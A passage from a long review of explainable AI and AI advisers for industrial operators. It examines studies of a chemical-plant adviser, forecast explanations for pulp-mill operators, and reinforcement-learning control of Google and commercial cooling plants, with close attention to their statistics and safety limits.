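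The adviser group's shorter response time in the last row of the table may be a worse result. Mietkiewicz and colleagues treat a shorter response time as better in every scenario, but Amazu and colleagues define it in scenario 3 as survival time, the time the participant kept the reactor temperature under control, up to 1,080 seconds. If both papers used the same measure, which seems likely, the adviser group did slightly worse, although the difference could be due to chance.

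The adviser also made no significant difference to how many people failed in any of the three scenarios. In scenario 3, only prioritising the alarms significantly lowered the failure rate (group 1 versus group 2, p = 0.034), and with dozens of comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Two other favourable results are weaker evidence than they seem. The grade for "overall performance" in the first two scenarios comes from recovery time, so it isn't separate evidence. Accuracy was better with the adviser in scenario 2, where it was measured as the squared distance from the middle of the range in the written procedure. However, the researchers filled in six missing values with zero, which is a perfect score on that scale.

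The adviser may have helped less in scenario 3 because its advice was hard to carry out. The learned policy kept raising and lowering the cooling setpoint to hold the reactor temperature, and Abbas and colleagues found that participants had trouble following these changes precisely while dealing with other alarms.

### Workload

On the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire with six scales, only frustration was lower with the adviser (p = 0.02). The overall score didn't differ between the groups (p = 0.59), so Mietkiewicz and colleagues' conclusion that the adviser reduced workload is broader than their tables support. If the six scales were independent, the chance of at least one crossing the usual 0.05 threshold by luck would be about one in four.

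Heart rates were also a little lower in the adviser group, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.09 depending on the test. These data came from only 31 people's smartwatches, and the researchers didn't adjust for differences between individuals.

### Situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated the situation and their own grasp of it on a questionnaire called SART. During the scenario, an observer used a method called SPAM, asking them three questions about what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected to change. The papers draw different conclusions, based on different evidence.

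| Claim | Evidence behind it |
| --- | --- |
| The adviser may reduce awareness (Mietkiewicz and colleagues, abstract) | SPAM, with and without the adviser: the adviser group scored lower on monitoring, intervention and the overall index, with no clear difference in planning |
| Awareness did not differ (Mietkiewicz and colleagues, questionnaire results) | SART, same comparison: no significant difference on any of ten items |
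| Awareness was lower with the adviser (Abbas and colleagues, results and discussion) | SART and SPAM, same comparison, averaged over the scenarios: both lower |
| The adviser increased awareness (Abbas and colleagues, abstract and conclusion) | The conclusion cites SART and eye tracking, although the results section interprets both as signs of lower awareness |

SART's scoring may have caused some of the confusion. The usual score adds a person's understanding to their supply of attention and subtracts the demands on that attention. Abbas and colleagues print a formula that subtracts supply from demand, so a lower score would mean better situation awareness.

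Within the adviser group, people who followed the advice more closely had higher SPAM scores, as did people who rated it as easier to understand. Because this compares users of the adviser only with one another, it can't show that having the adviser raised anyone's awareness. People who already understood the situation may have found the advice easier to follow.

The evidence for a loss is stronger, although the test wasn't quite fair. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) list the SPAM questions in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. For the first question, participants had to say which alarm they should check first and why, but the adviser group had to say what the adviser's suggestion was about. Many participants got this question around the sixth minute, whereas the adviser group got it as early as the second. The adviser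 group's lower scores could be partly due to the different question and its earlier timing.

The third question, about what would change after the participant's action, apparently had the same wording for everyone, and the adviser group scored lower on the matching scale too, so some real loss of situation awareness seems likely. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through a full procedure take longer but understand the situation better. They also note that two earlier studies of decision support in nuclear plants, which reported lower workload and faster responses, didn't measure situation awareness.

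### Trust in the adviser

Only the adviser group rated its trust in the adviser, and only once, at the end. Abbas and colleagues report correlations with these ratings but no comparison of trust with and without explanations. People who trusted the adviser more had reacted faster. Their trust may have led them to act sooner, or a session that went well may have led them to rate the adviser more highly. One participant relied on the written procedures instead of the adviser and failed, yet gave the adviser a higher trust score than a participant who had followed its advice.

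Observers saw many participants use the on-screen procedures instead of the adviser, and some turned to the adviser only when time was short. When participants followed both, they sometimes thought the two conflicted, lost trust in the adviser and stopped using it. The adviser's steps were a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the situation. Showing participants which steps had been left out, and why, might have prevented some of these apparent conflicts.

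Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding suggestions at first, so that operators use their own judgement and ask for help when they need it. This might protect operators' awareness, but it would delay the early warning that probably made the adviser group faster. The researchers did not test this approach with any of their four groups.

### How to test the explanation itself

Comparing groups 3 and 4 measures the effect of having an adviser. The suggestion box supplied an early warning, a shorter procedure, an exact value, a diagnosis and a list of consequences together, so the results can't show how much the reasons contributed. They also can't show whether people would have rejected a bad recommendation, because the researchers didn't deliberately vary the quality of the advice.

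To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study would give all participants the same advice at the same moment. In scenario 1, everyone would see the recommendation to switch to manual and set the flow to 5.6 m³/h. Half would also be shown that the flow is low in automatic mode, that the valve has probably failed, and how the pressure will fall if they do nothing. Everyone would answer the same SPAM questions at the same times.

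Some of the advice would have to be wrong. In some cases, the stated reason would contradict something else on the screen, such as a normal reading on a second flow meter. In others, a faulty sensor would make the reason look sensible, as the drifting thermometer did at the column.

Groups of 23 would probably be too small. Suppose 80% of people accept a bad recommendation when it comes without reasons and 50% accept it when it comes with them. If each person saw one bad recommendation, researchers would need nearly 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer people if each saw several.

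## Explanations designed with pulp mill operators

Most volunteers in the formaldehyde study were students, but researchers in Sweden have worked with professional operators from the pulp industry, where mills use the Kraft process to separate wood chemically into fibres for paper. *Improving Artificial Intelligence Through User Feedback in eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Systems* (Hashmati and Wärnberg, 2024), a master's thesis written with ABB, describes the main steps. Wood chips soak for about an hour in white liquor, a hot solution of sodium hydroxide and sodium sulfide. They then enter the digester, where heat and pressure break down most of the lignin, the substance that binds the fibres together. The mill then washes and bleaches the pulp.

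Operators at the digester try to hold the Kappa number, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, steady. Their main control is the H-factor, which combines cooking time and temperature into one number. A higher H-factor removes more lignin and so lowers the Kappa number. But chips vary in size and moisture, so the same H-factor can give a different result with the next load. Operators estimate the likely effect in their heads, look at how earlier changes turned out and talk to colleagues.

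### The EXPLAIN project and its forecast

The EXPLAIN project ran from May 2022 to spring 2025, with 15 partners in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands and eight use cases, including pulp digesters, mineral flotation, power plants and circuit board inspection. Its guidebook describes a development process in which plant staff see explanations while engineers are still training the model, review what it has learned before release, and comment on its output once it is in use.

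*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the partners' display for the digester. It shows a forecast of the Kappa number for the next 90 minutes, and the operator decides how to respond. The forecast comes from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each sensor and each earlier reading.

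According to the thesis, a change to the H-factor takes five to six hours to affect the Kappa number. An operator who changes the H-factor now can't affect the Kappa number within a 90-minute forecast. The forecast can warn her that off-target pulp is about to leave the digester, which helps her colleagues in washing and bleaching, but too late for her to correct that pulp with the H-factor. Hashmati and colleagues themselves say that operators need a forecast of several hours.

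*Explainable AI for the Process Industry*, a page from the designer Fikret's portfolio, describes a system that recommended how to use bleaching chemicals at a pulp and paper mill. Few operators adopted it. Most had years of experience and found it hard to trust a system that didn't always agree with them. They wanted to know why it recommended an action, how it worked, how certain it was, what would happen if they did something else, and how following the advice would affect other important process values.

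### Why delays make explanations hard to read

A forecasting model takes in hours of readings from every sensor. In a hypothetical case, 40 sensors read every ten minutes for six hours would supply 1,440 readings for a single forecast, and an explanation could give each one a weight. Readings taken ten minutes apart are often nearly identical, so the model could rely on either with much the same result. The exact time that gets the weight may therefore mean very little, as with the two gauges on one tank.

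The cause of a high Kappa number may also have occurred five hours earlier. By the time the pulp comes out, the operator may have changed the H-factor again, and chips from a different pile may be in the digester. A chart might show that the temperature at 6 a.m. mattered most, but to use that information, she has to know which chips were cooking then and what the night-shift operator was trying to do.

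One alternative is to show a similar situation from the past and what the operators did then. In tests of the flotation dashboard, operators found such examples helpful in principle. But the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook reports that the prototype could confuse them because it drew the old trends on top of the current ones.

### What the operators asked for

Hashmati and colleagues used participatory design, in which future users help design the product, to find out how operators would like to respond to a forecast. Twelve operators took part. The researchers interviewed five in a control room, ran a workshop with six working in pairs, and tested the resulting design with three who hadn't seen it before. According to the thesis, the operators in the interviews, and most of those in the workshop, worked in bleaching, not at the digester. They used similar systems, and some had experience of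 both jobs, but a bleaching operator may not need the same information as a digester operator, who waits six hours for a result.

At the workshop, the researchers handed out paper versions of several ideas and invited the operators to change, add to or throw away any of them. In one idea, operators rated each forecast. In another, they drew their own forecast and marked the sensors they had based it on. Operators competed for points in one scoring system and collected them as a team in another.

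The operators doubted they would keep rating forecasts for long. As one put it, "you do not directly benefit from it". When they gave feedback, they wanted to learn something useful about the process straight away. They also wanted an overview of the sensors behind the forecast, and statistics showing whether the AI was improving. They rejected competition because everyone on the shift had the same goal. Team scoring was more popular at the workshop, but the three operators in the final test were sceptical of collecting points at all.

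The operators most liked the idea of a forecast they could experiment with. In the final design, an operator can drag an action (such as a new H-factor) or an outside influence (such as wet chips) onto the graph and see the forecast change. One of the three testers said that operators "guess a lot" today and that he would like to try things out this way. The researchers had brought a rough version of the idea to the workshop, where the operators endorsed and improved it. Hashmati and colleagues acknowledge that their suggestions may have biased the results, and they recommend that future studies begin with a session in which operators come up with ideas themselves.

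The three testers each used a clickable mock-up for about 45 minutes. A mock-up can show whether people understand a graph and want it, but probably not whether the recalculated forecast would be right.

That is a serious gap, because a model can forecast well and still answer "what if" questions badly. Suppose operators at a mill have usually raised the H-factor when they expected a high Kappa number. The mill's records would then show high H-factors alongside high Kappa numbers, even though each increase lowered the Kappa number. A model trained on those records could predict that longer cooking leaves more lignin in the pulp. An experienced operator would notice an answer in the wrong direction but might miss one that was half the correct size. Engineers could check the model's answers against deliberate changes to the H-factor, much like the step tests they use for predictive controllers.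 Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, also designed counterfactual explanations, which show what would change the output, for pulp and paper operators. Any such explanation needs the same check if operators are going to act on it.

### Choosing between models

The final design also lets operators choose from several forecasting models. One might work better when the chips are wet and another when they are dry. The idea came from the designers' own brainstorming, and Hashmati and colleagues support it mainly with earlier research in which comparing predictions increased users' trust. The guidebook reports that operators who tested the flotation dashboard liked being able to explore different models but found the sensor overview more useful.

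Hashmati and colleagues describe the choice as a quick form of feedback and a kind of natural selection, in which operators gradually stop using inaccurate models and others replace them. Even if operators always chose well, this could eliminate a useful model. If the wet-chip model is best on one day in ten, operators will use it only 10% of the time, and the mill might retire it. Operators may also prefer a model because its forecasts match their expectations. The mill can instead run every model in the background and compare each forecast with the Kappa number measured later.

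### Fourteen operators at two sites

In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a transformer's forecasts with 14 control room operators, six from pulp production and eight from mining. The mining operators run flotation, in which air bubbles lift valuable minerals out of a mixture of ground ore and water. In both flotation and pulping, small adjustments can have large, delayed effects.

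The dashboard showed the forecast, how often the predicted value would fall within certain intervals, a weight for each sensor (feature importance), and graphs of all the sensors' readings over a period the operator selected. The sessions took place on site but, for safety reasons, outside the control room. The researchers used three measures.

| Measure | What each operator did |
| --- | --- |
| Subjective comparison | Described each explanation aloud while using it, then compared them |
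| Forward simulatability | Used the explanations to predict a forecast hidden under a piece of paper |
| Subjective satisfaction | Answered interview questions and a questionnaire with five-point scales |

In the comparison, operators who knew less about AI had considerable trouble saying what the feature importance view showed when they had to describe it before anyone explained it to them. Operators used the view as a guide to which sensors to look at more closely. Another display, which showed the weight the model gave each sensor at each moment, was mostly redundant. Because the operators could see all the explanations while comparing them, the study can't show which one would be most useful alone.

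In the prediction task, only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators relied on the explanations, and these four had earlier shown a better understanding of them. (The group sizes don't match the six and eight reported elsewhere in the paper.) The others looked at the sensors they normally trust and judged where the process was heading, as they do at work. Brorsson and colleagues suggest that these operators fell back on habit because they didn't fully understand the explanations, or because the task was so similar to their job.

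The explanations may also have lacked information the operators needed. The sensor weights appear to be the ones this type of model computes internally. Unlike the SHAP values for the compressors, such weights have no plus or minus sign. They show that the model relied heavily on chip moisture, for example, but not whether moisture pushed the forecast up or down. So even an operator who understands the weights well can't tell from them which way the hidden curve goes.

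Brorsson and colleagues publish no scores from the satisfaction questionnaire, so readers can't tell whether the operators were satisfied. All eight flotation operators struggled to find what they needed in the prediction task, and only follow-up questions in the interviews revealed that the dashboard lacked some of the sensors they normally use. A low satisfaction score would have indicated a problem without identifying what to add.

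### What predicting the forecast can and can't test

Forward simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict a model's output from its explanation. It tests understanding better than a satisfaction score does because the person's prediction can be checked against the forecast under the paper. The satisfaction questionnaire reproduced in the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook asks people whether they agree that the explanation helped them understand how the software works. Someone who has misunderstood the software can sincerely agree, and people can be just as satisfied and mistaken after engineers update the model.

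The prediction task also partly tests the explanation's fidelity, since a description unrelated to the model wouldn't help anyone predict its output. But Brorsson and colleagues don't report how many of the operators' predictions were correct, so their study shows which strategies people used but not how well they understood the model.

Even a high number of correct predictions could have been misleading. Suppose an operator who ignores the explanations can tell whether the Kappa number will rise or fall 80% of the time, and the model is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, their predictions match when both are right (72% of cases) and when both are wrong (2%). The operator would predict the model's output correctly 74% of the time without understanding the model at all.

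As a remedy, Brorsson and colleagues follow earlier research in recommending that half the hidden forecasts be correct and half incorrect. An operator who predicts only what the plant will do would then match the model half the time, so anyone who scores well above that must have learned something about the model. Researchers could also have each operator predict similar cases with and without the explanations, to measure how much the explanations help.

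A balanced test includes wrong forecasts, but it doesn't measure whether operators can catch them. If a stuck moisture meter makes the model predict too low a Kappa number, an operator who understands the explanation perfectly will predict the same wrong number and get full marks. As with the drifting thermometer, only evidence from outside the model can reveal the error, so a plant that wants to know whether operators would notice it needs a separate test.

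### From an operator's comment to a retrained model

In the design by Hashmati and colleagues, an operator can mark any part of a forecast as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected, and can add a comment or drag in the sensors she thinks are responsible. ABB wanted simple feedback to take at most ten seconds and detailed feedback at most a minute. It also wanted to avoid pop-ups that could distract operators during an upset.

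If an operator added wet chips to the graph, the forecast on her screen would change at once, but the model would stay the same until engineers retrained it. Her comment may help them retrain it, but her own estimate of the Kappa number probably won't, because the mill will soon measure the true value. Engineers need her to report what the sensors don't record, such as a wet load of chips or a broken meter. Hashmati and colleagues describe this as labelling the data, most of which is currently unlabelled.

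The measured value can also be misleading when forecasts come early enough for operators to act on them. Suppose a six-hour forecast predicts a Kappa number of 34, the operator raises the H-factor, and the pulp comes out at 30. The forecast looks four points too high, but it may have correctly predicted what would have happened if she had not acted. Engineers who retrain the model on such cases have to include the operators' actions, or the model may learn to stop giving useful warnings.

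Hashmati and Wärnberg list ABB's requirements, which don't allow an operator's feedback to retrain the running model directly. A data scientist should first sort through the feedback and compare its possible effects on the model. Operators could perhaps retrain a separate, private copy to see how the forecast would change if the model followed their reasoning more closely.

The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook gives a reason for this caution. Two operators may describe the same situation differently, and the guidebook recommends considering their experience when weighting their comments. But ABB asked that the software not store personal information about who gave the feedback. A mill could record only whether the commenter had more than ten years in the job, but in a small crew that might be enough to identify them. Neither document includes a solution.

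Operators care about what happens to their suggestions. When they propose an improvement to the current control system, they talk to the system engineers, who either make the change or explain why not. ABB wanted the new system to show operators how their feedback might affect the model, and it recognised an ethical problem in encouraging feedback that engineers might disregard. In the published design, operators can look up old comments alongside the forecast at the time and see statistics on how the AI has improved. The description doesn't mention replies to individual comments, so operators might never find out whether anyone used theirs.

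Improvement statistics could also overstate the effect of the comments, because a model trained on another year of data may improve without them. To separate the two effects, engineers could retrain the model twice on the same data, once with the comments and once without, and test both versions on later weeks. None of the studies with pulp mill operators reports such a test, or any model retrained with operators' comments.

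### After the prototypes

It is also unclear whether digester operators ever used the forecast in their daily work. In May 2024, Hashmati and Wärnberg wrote that ABB's dashboard was not yet deployed. ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* summarises results from the European research programme that included EXPLAIN. It lists four prototypes that reached at least level 6 of 9 on a standard scale of technical readiness, roughly a working demonstration under realistic conditions. These are for anomaly detection, vibration monitoring, product inspection and flotation, and none is for the digester. One partner sells the vibration tool, and another uses the inspection tool internally.

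Södra's *ExplAIn Honored for AI Innovation* (2025), a news item from the pulp producer that took part in the project, says the AI can predict what will happen in the cooking process and give earlier warnings. It gives no accuracy figures and doesn't say whether operators use the system.

Hashmati and colleagues call for long-term studies. These would need to show whether operators still use the graph and leave comments after a year, and whether the Kappa number has become steadier. Three operators liked a mock-up over 45 minutes, which is weak evidence for either outcome, especially since Fikret's bleaching operators had a real system available and mostly did not use it.

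## Cooling plants whose model is retrained every day

Fikret's bleaching operators mostly didn't use their AI adviser, but operators at Google's data centres used theirs and then asked whether the software could carry out its own recommendations.

### From recommendations to direct control

Data centre servers turn electricity into heat, which chillers, pumps and cooling towers remove. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe the first version of Google's system. The team trained an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task, on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness. This is the building's total energy use divided by the energy used for computing. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check each recommendation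 against the operating limits.

In a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% and the overhead (all energy not used for computing) by 15%, so cooling must have made up about three-eighths of the overhead. At a hypothetical site with 0.12 units of overhead per unit of computing, cooling would fall from 0.045 to 0.027 units, reducing the building's total energy use by only 1.6%. The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day, with the recommendations switched on and later off. It doesn't show how much the weather or the servers' workload contributed.

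Operators told the developers that the system had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore moved to closed-loop control in 2017, as Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The new system chose settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. No operator could have read and judged that many recommendations on top of other work.

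Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per ton of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%, measured against the plant's historical performance. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to more training data, but a comparison with past performance can't separate the effect of more data from the effects of changes in weather, load or equipment. The 30% also can't be compared with the earlier 40%, because the two figures use different measures.

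### Limits and a way out

Google's post lists eight safety mechanisms, grouped here by when they act.

| When | Mechanism |
| --- | --- |
| Before an action | Discard actions in which the model has low confidence; check the rest against limits set by the operators, then again in the local control system |
| During control | Monitor continuously for violations; keep the cloud software and the plant in constant communication |
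| When leaving AI control | Switch automatically to a neutral state after a violation; make the transfer smooth; fall back on the old rules; let a person override the AI at any time |

None of these mechanisms explains why the software chose a setting. The operators could base their trust on knowing the limits on the software's actions and knowing that they could stop it. These limits have an advantage over explanations because they stay the same when the model is retrained, so operators don't have to relearn them with every version.

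Limits don't reveal an action that is safe but wasteful, and switching out of AI control manually helps only if the plant is still in a condition the old rules can handle. At the refineries Krebsbach and Musliner visited, operators often took over when advanced control had already pushed the plant to the edge of its operating range. Google deliberately kept its system within a narrower range, even though this reduced the savings.

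### BCOOLER at two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called BCOOLER. The researchers worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to adapt Google's core algorithm for two sites outside Google's data centres. One was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

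In these plants, a chiller moves heat out of the chilled water that cools the building and into a second loop, the condenser water. Cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. Making the condenser water colder takes more power at the towers but less at the chiller, and the best balance depends on the weather and the load. Trane's existing controller used fixed rules.

BCOOLER repeated the same steps every five minutes:

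1. Read 50 measurements, which the team had selected from 176.
2. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within 59 limits on the settings themselves.
3. Use an ensemble of ten networks to predict, for each combination, the energy use and 24 other quantities that had limits, such as the highest water temperature.
4. Discard every combination for which the ensemble predicted a violation.
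5. Apply the combination with the best score.

The networks started from different random weights, so they disagreed most where they had little data. BCOOLER used the standard deviation of their predictions, the spread, as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit, it kept a combination only if

predicted value + spread ≤ limit

and it normally chose the combination with the lowest

predicted energy use + spread

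In a constructed example, the supply water must not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C) in the next 15 minutes, and the combinations differ only in the chilled water setpoint.

| Setpoint | Predicted power | Predicted highest temperature | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 °F | 400 ± 2 kW | 43.0 ± 0.2 °F | Allowed, score 402 |
| 43 °F | 392 ± 3 kW | 44.1 ± 0.3 °F | Allowed, score 395: chosen |
| 43.5 °F | 388 ± 9 kW | 44.5 ± 0.4 °F | Allowed, score 397 |
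| 44 °F | 384 ± 4 kW | 44.8 ± 0.5 °F | Discarded, since 45.3 exceeds 45 |

A policy network like the one for the compressors outputs only an action. BCOOLER also predicted the consequences of the alternatives it rejected, so it had already computed the answer to "why not 44 °F?" That answer would have been faithful, because these predictions determined the choice.

BCOOLER explored in 5% of cases, about 14 times a day. In those cases it subtracted the spread instead of adding it, then picked a setting at random, with better-scoring settings more likely to be picked. In the example, 43.5 °F would be the most likely pick, because it might save the most energy and the networks' predictions for it differ. If every move were explained as "this setting is expected to use the least energy", the explanation would be false for these moves.

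### What changes overnight

The team retrained the model every day on all the data collected up to then. Suppose BCOOLER explores 43.5 °F several times, and the prediction stays at 388 kW while its spread shrinks from 9 to 3. The score improves from 397 to 391, and the next day BCOOLER chooses 43.5 °F under the same conditions. The choice changed only because the prediction became more certain, while the plant and the goal stayed the same. An operator could easily understand this reason but would be unlikely to guess it.

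Even with daily retraining, the model can also take longer than a day to reflect a change in the plant. One day adds about 300 examples, and a month adds about 10,000. When a technician cleans a fouled heat exchanger or recalibrates a sensor, the plant's data change at once, but after two months of training, the first day of new data would make up less than 2% of the total. Luo and colleagues saw such jumps in their sensor data. Several times during the trial, engineers also improved the software that carried out BCOOLER's commands.

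### A horizon that facility managers could understand

Reinforcement learning usually adds up all future rewards but gives later ones less weight, which is called discounting. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, energy used an hour from now counts for 89% of its value and energy used a day from now for 6%, so the total doesn't correspond to any meter reading.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the model to predict average power over a fixed period, 15 minutes in the final system, without discounting. One reason was that facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand than discounting. They also cite research in which this kind of target performed no worse. In addition, the highest or lowest temperature over a period is awkward to learn with the usual discounted methods.

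A manager can check a prediction of 392 kW over the next 15 minutes against the power meter once that time has passed. But the paper doesn't report testing whether managers understood the predictions, or even whether they saw them.

The model's 15-minute predictions were too short for deciding when to stop a chiller. The plant's limits let a chiller switch on and off at most once every two hours, so the decision had to allow for the cooling needed over that time. The team wrote separate rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the model. An explanation based on the model's predictions would therefore be wrong for chiller starts and stops.

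### Accurate models that ignored their own actions

The team's most important finding was that a model could have a low prediction error even though its predictions often didn't change at all when the researchers changed the settings in its input. The team had less than a year of data from Trane's controller, whose fixed rules had kept many settings the same throughout. The model had learned to predict energy use from the weather, the load and other readings instead.

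Suppose the chilled water setpoint has always been 42 °F. A model that predicts energy use from load and weather alone may be within 2% of the meter every day, yet it predicts the same energy use at 43 °F as at 42 °F. That is harmless in a forecast, but a controller has to choose among 100,000 combinations of settings by their predicted effects. If the predictions are nearly the same, the choice depends on noise.

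The digester's forecast could have had a similar weakness, but nobody reported testing for it at the pulp mill. A second team at Google independently found signs of this weakness. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) compared models for controlling fans and water valves on a server floor. They trained one on a week of records from the existing controllers and another on three hours in which the software varied the controls at random within safe ranges. The first model had 56 times as much data, but the existing controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model trained on their records could learn that fixed difference instead of the effect of the fans and valves.

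Each model then controlled the floor for about a day. In a comparison restricted to similar conditions, power and water cost about 7% more with the model trained on records (117.9 compared with 110.2). The test was short, but the result supports Luo and colleagues' explanation. Equinix, which runs data centres, warns in *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) that obsolete data make helpful recommendations impossible. Even up-to-date data aren't enough if the settings in them never vary.

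Researchers still often judge such models by how accurate their forecasts are. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that papers rarely connect that accuracy to the energy actually saved.

### Turning a sensitivity test into a release test

To detect the problem, Luo and colleagues wrote "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on their code. They first used experts' knowledge and past data from comparable conditions to work out how the plant should respond to a change in one setting. For example, when the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) was 55 to 60 °F, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. They collected a few dozen such relationships.

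Each test took one moment from the data and changed only one setting. In one published example, the test raised or lowered the chilled water setpoint by 0.5 °F from 42 °F and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. A warmer setpoint normally saves energy because the chiller does less work.

The tests soon became too numerous to inspect by hand, so the team combined them into one score:

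score = average over relationships of [average over data points of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ norm]

Lower values are better. The norm puts different quantities on a common scale. For most relationships, the norm was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy use, the team chose a constant by hand because most of the variation in energy use came from the weather.

The following example uses invented numbers and a norm of 10 kW. Model A ignores the settings, and model B has learned some of their effects.

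| Change in one setting | Expected | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chilled water setpoint up 0.5 °F | −4 kW | 0 | −3 kW |
| One condenser pump fewer | −30 kW | 0 | −24 kW |
| Condenser water 1 °F colder | −2 kW | 0 | +1 kW |
| Score | | 1.20 | 0.33 |

Model B is clearly better for control, even if model A has the lower prediction error. But a controller using B would warm the condenser water when it should cool it, and the combined score hardly reflects this because it depends mostly on errors in large effects. A plant could add a rule that no important relationship may have the wrong sign.

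The combined score became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To improve the score, the team cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions its own part of the network with its own inputs. They had about ten times as much data from Trane's controller as from BCOOLER, but they stopped training on it because the controller's fixed patterns of operation hid the effect of the condenser pumps. The team accepted that some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error.

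The calculation is much like the sensitivity test on the compressor policy. Bezold and colleagues used that test only to describe the policy, whereas Luo and colleagues wrote down the correct responses beforehand and could reject a model that gave wrong ones. Because the correct responses come from outside the model, the test provides evidence about the plant as well as the model.

The expected responses can be wrong or out of date. For example, the correct response may change if a heat exchanger fouls after the team writes the test. Changing one setting at a time can also miss effects that depend on two settings together. And the team redesigned the model until it scored well, so the score was no longer an independent check of that design.

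A test based on experts' expectations could also reject a model that has learned something the experts don't know. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao recalls learning new things from Google's system about a plant he had helped to design. When a model's predicted response differs from the expected one, cautiously trying that one change in the plant can settle which is right.

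Luo and colleagues don't publish a pass mark for the tests. They also don't say whether every daily retrained model had to pass or only models with a new design did. This matters a great deal for a plant that gets a new model every morning.

### What the operators were told

All of this information went to the developers, and the paper describes no display that showed operators why BCOOLER had chosen a setting or what had changed since the day before. The operator of the building management system had a switch that had to be on before BCOOLER could control the plant. Control went back to Trane's rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no allowed action. The developers and Trane could also stop BCOOLER whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices. After a manual stop, Trane had to turn the switch back on by hand.

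As at Google, the people in charge of the plant relied mainly on limits and the ability to take back control. The limits needed a lot of work, because facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable but had never had to list every such situation in advance, in a form a computer could use. Some limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no allowed action. Others stopped it from doing things that Trane's own controller did regularly. The developers found several of these by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax them.

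BCOOLER learned to set a chiller to 47 °F, although the supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F. The limit applied to the reading of a main sensor, and the sensor inside the chiller read 2 °F higher, so a setpoint of 47 °F gave a reading of 45 °F at the main sensor. An operator who saw only the setpoint and the limit could reasonably conclude that the software had broken the limit and switch it off. A one-line note about the difference between the sensors would have prevented this.

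From the note, she would also have known what to watch. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor that afternoon, a setpoint of 47 °F would then produce water at 47 °F, and the model would keep allowing for the old error until it was retrained on new data. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water had been too warm all along, even though every check based on that sensor passed.

Nobody could usefully read a full report on each of some 90 models in three months, but the unit tests could also have supplied short explanations for operators. An experienced operator can judge and try out a claim such as "Half a degree warmer saves about 3 kW". If the figure changed sharply overnight, she would have a specific reason to ask the engineers what had happened.

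### Three months of alternating days

At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rules took turns controlling the plant, one day each, for three months. Both therefore ran in similar weather, and because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover because the other controller's actions were still affecting the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load, and weighted the results by how often those conditions occurred.

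BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Both controllers broke some of the limits on temperatures and other readings, and BCOOLER kept within them about as reliably as Trane's. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trial, so the saving over an average plant may be larger. The trial is far stronger evidence than a single day with the AI on and off.

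The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that there is less to optimise when equipment runs near its maximum capacity. The season of a trial therefore affects the savings it measures, as an example with invented figures illustrates.

| Conditions | Saving | Share of hours in autumn | Share of hours in summer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cool, low load | 18% | 60% | 20% |
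| Hot, high load | 3% | 40% | 80% |
| Average saving | | 12% | 6% |

The published savings map for one site covers mid-July to the start of November. Luo and colleagues argue that the varied weather in that period makes BCOOLER more likely to work all year. That seems fair, but the savings could still differ a lot between seasons.

At one site, the cumulative saving also grew over time. BCOOLER may have improved by learning from more data, but the team also fixed software during the trial, and larger savings were possible in autumn. The trial results don't show how much each factor contributed.

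It also can't show what any single change to the model contributed. Because the plant kept changing, a fair comparison of two versions would have required running them side by side long enough to cover many conditions. Luo and colleagues describe eight kinds of improvement, and testing each for three months would have taken two years. The 9% and 13% are therefore results for the whole system, including daily retraining and the engineers who looked after it. A manager can use them to decide whether to adopt such a system, but they don't show whether tomorrow's model will work well. The plant's rules on changes should specify how much evidence each new version needs.

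### Later systems

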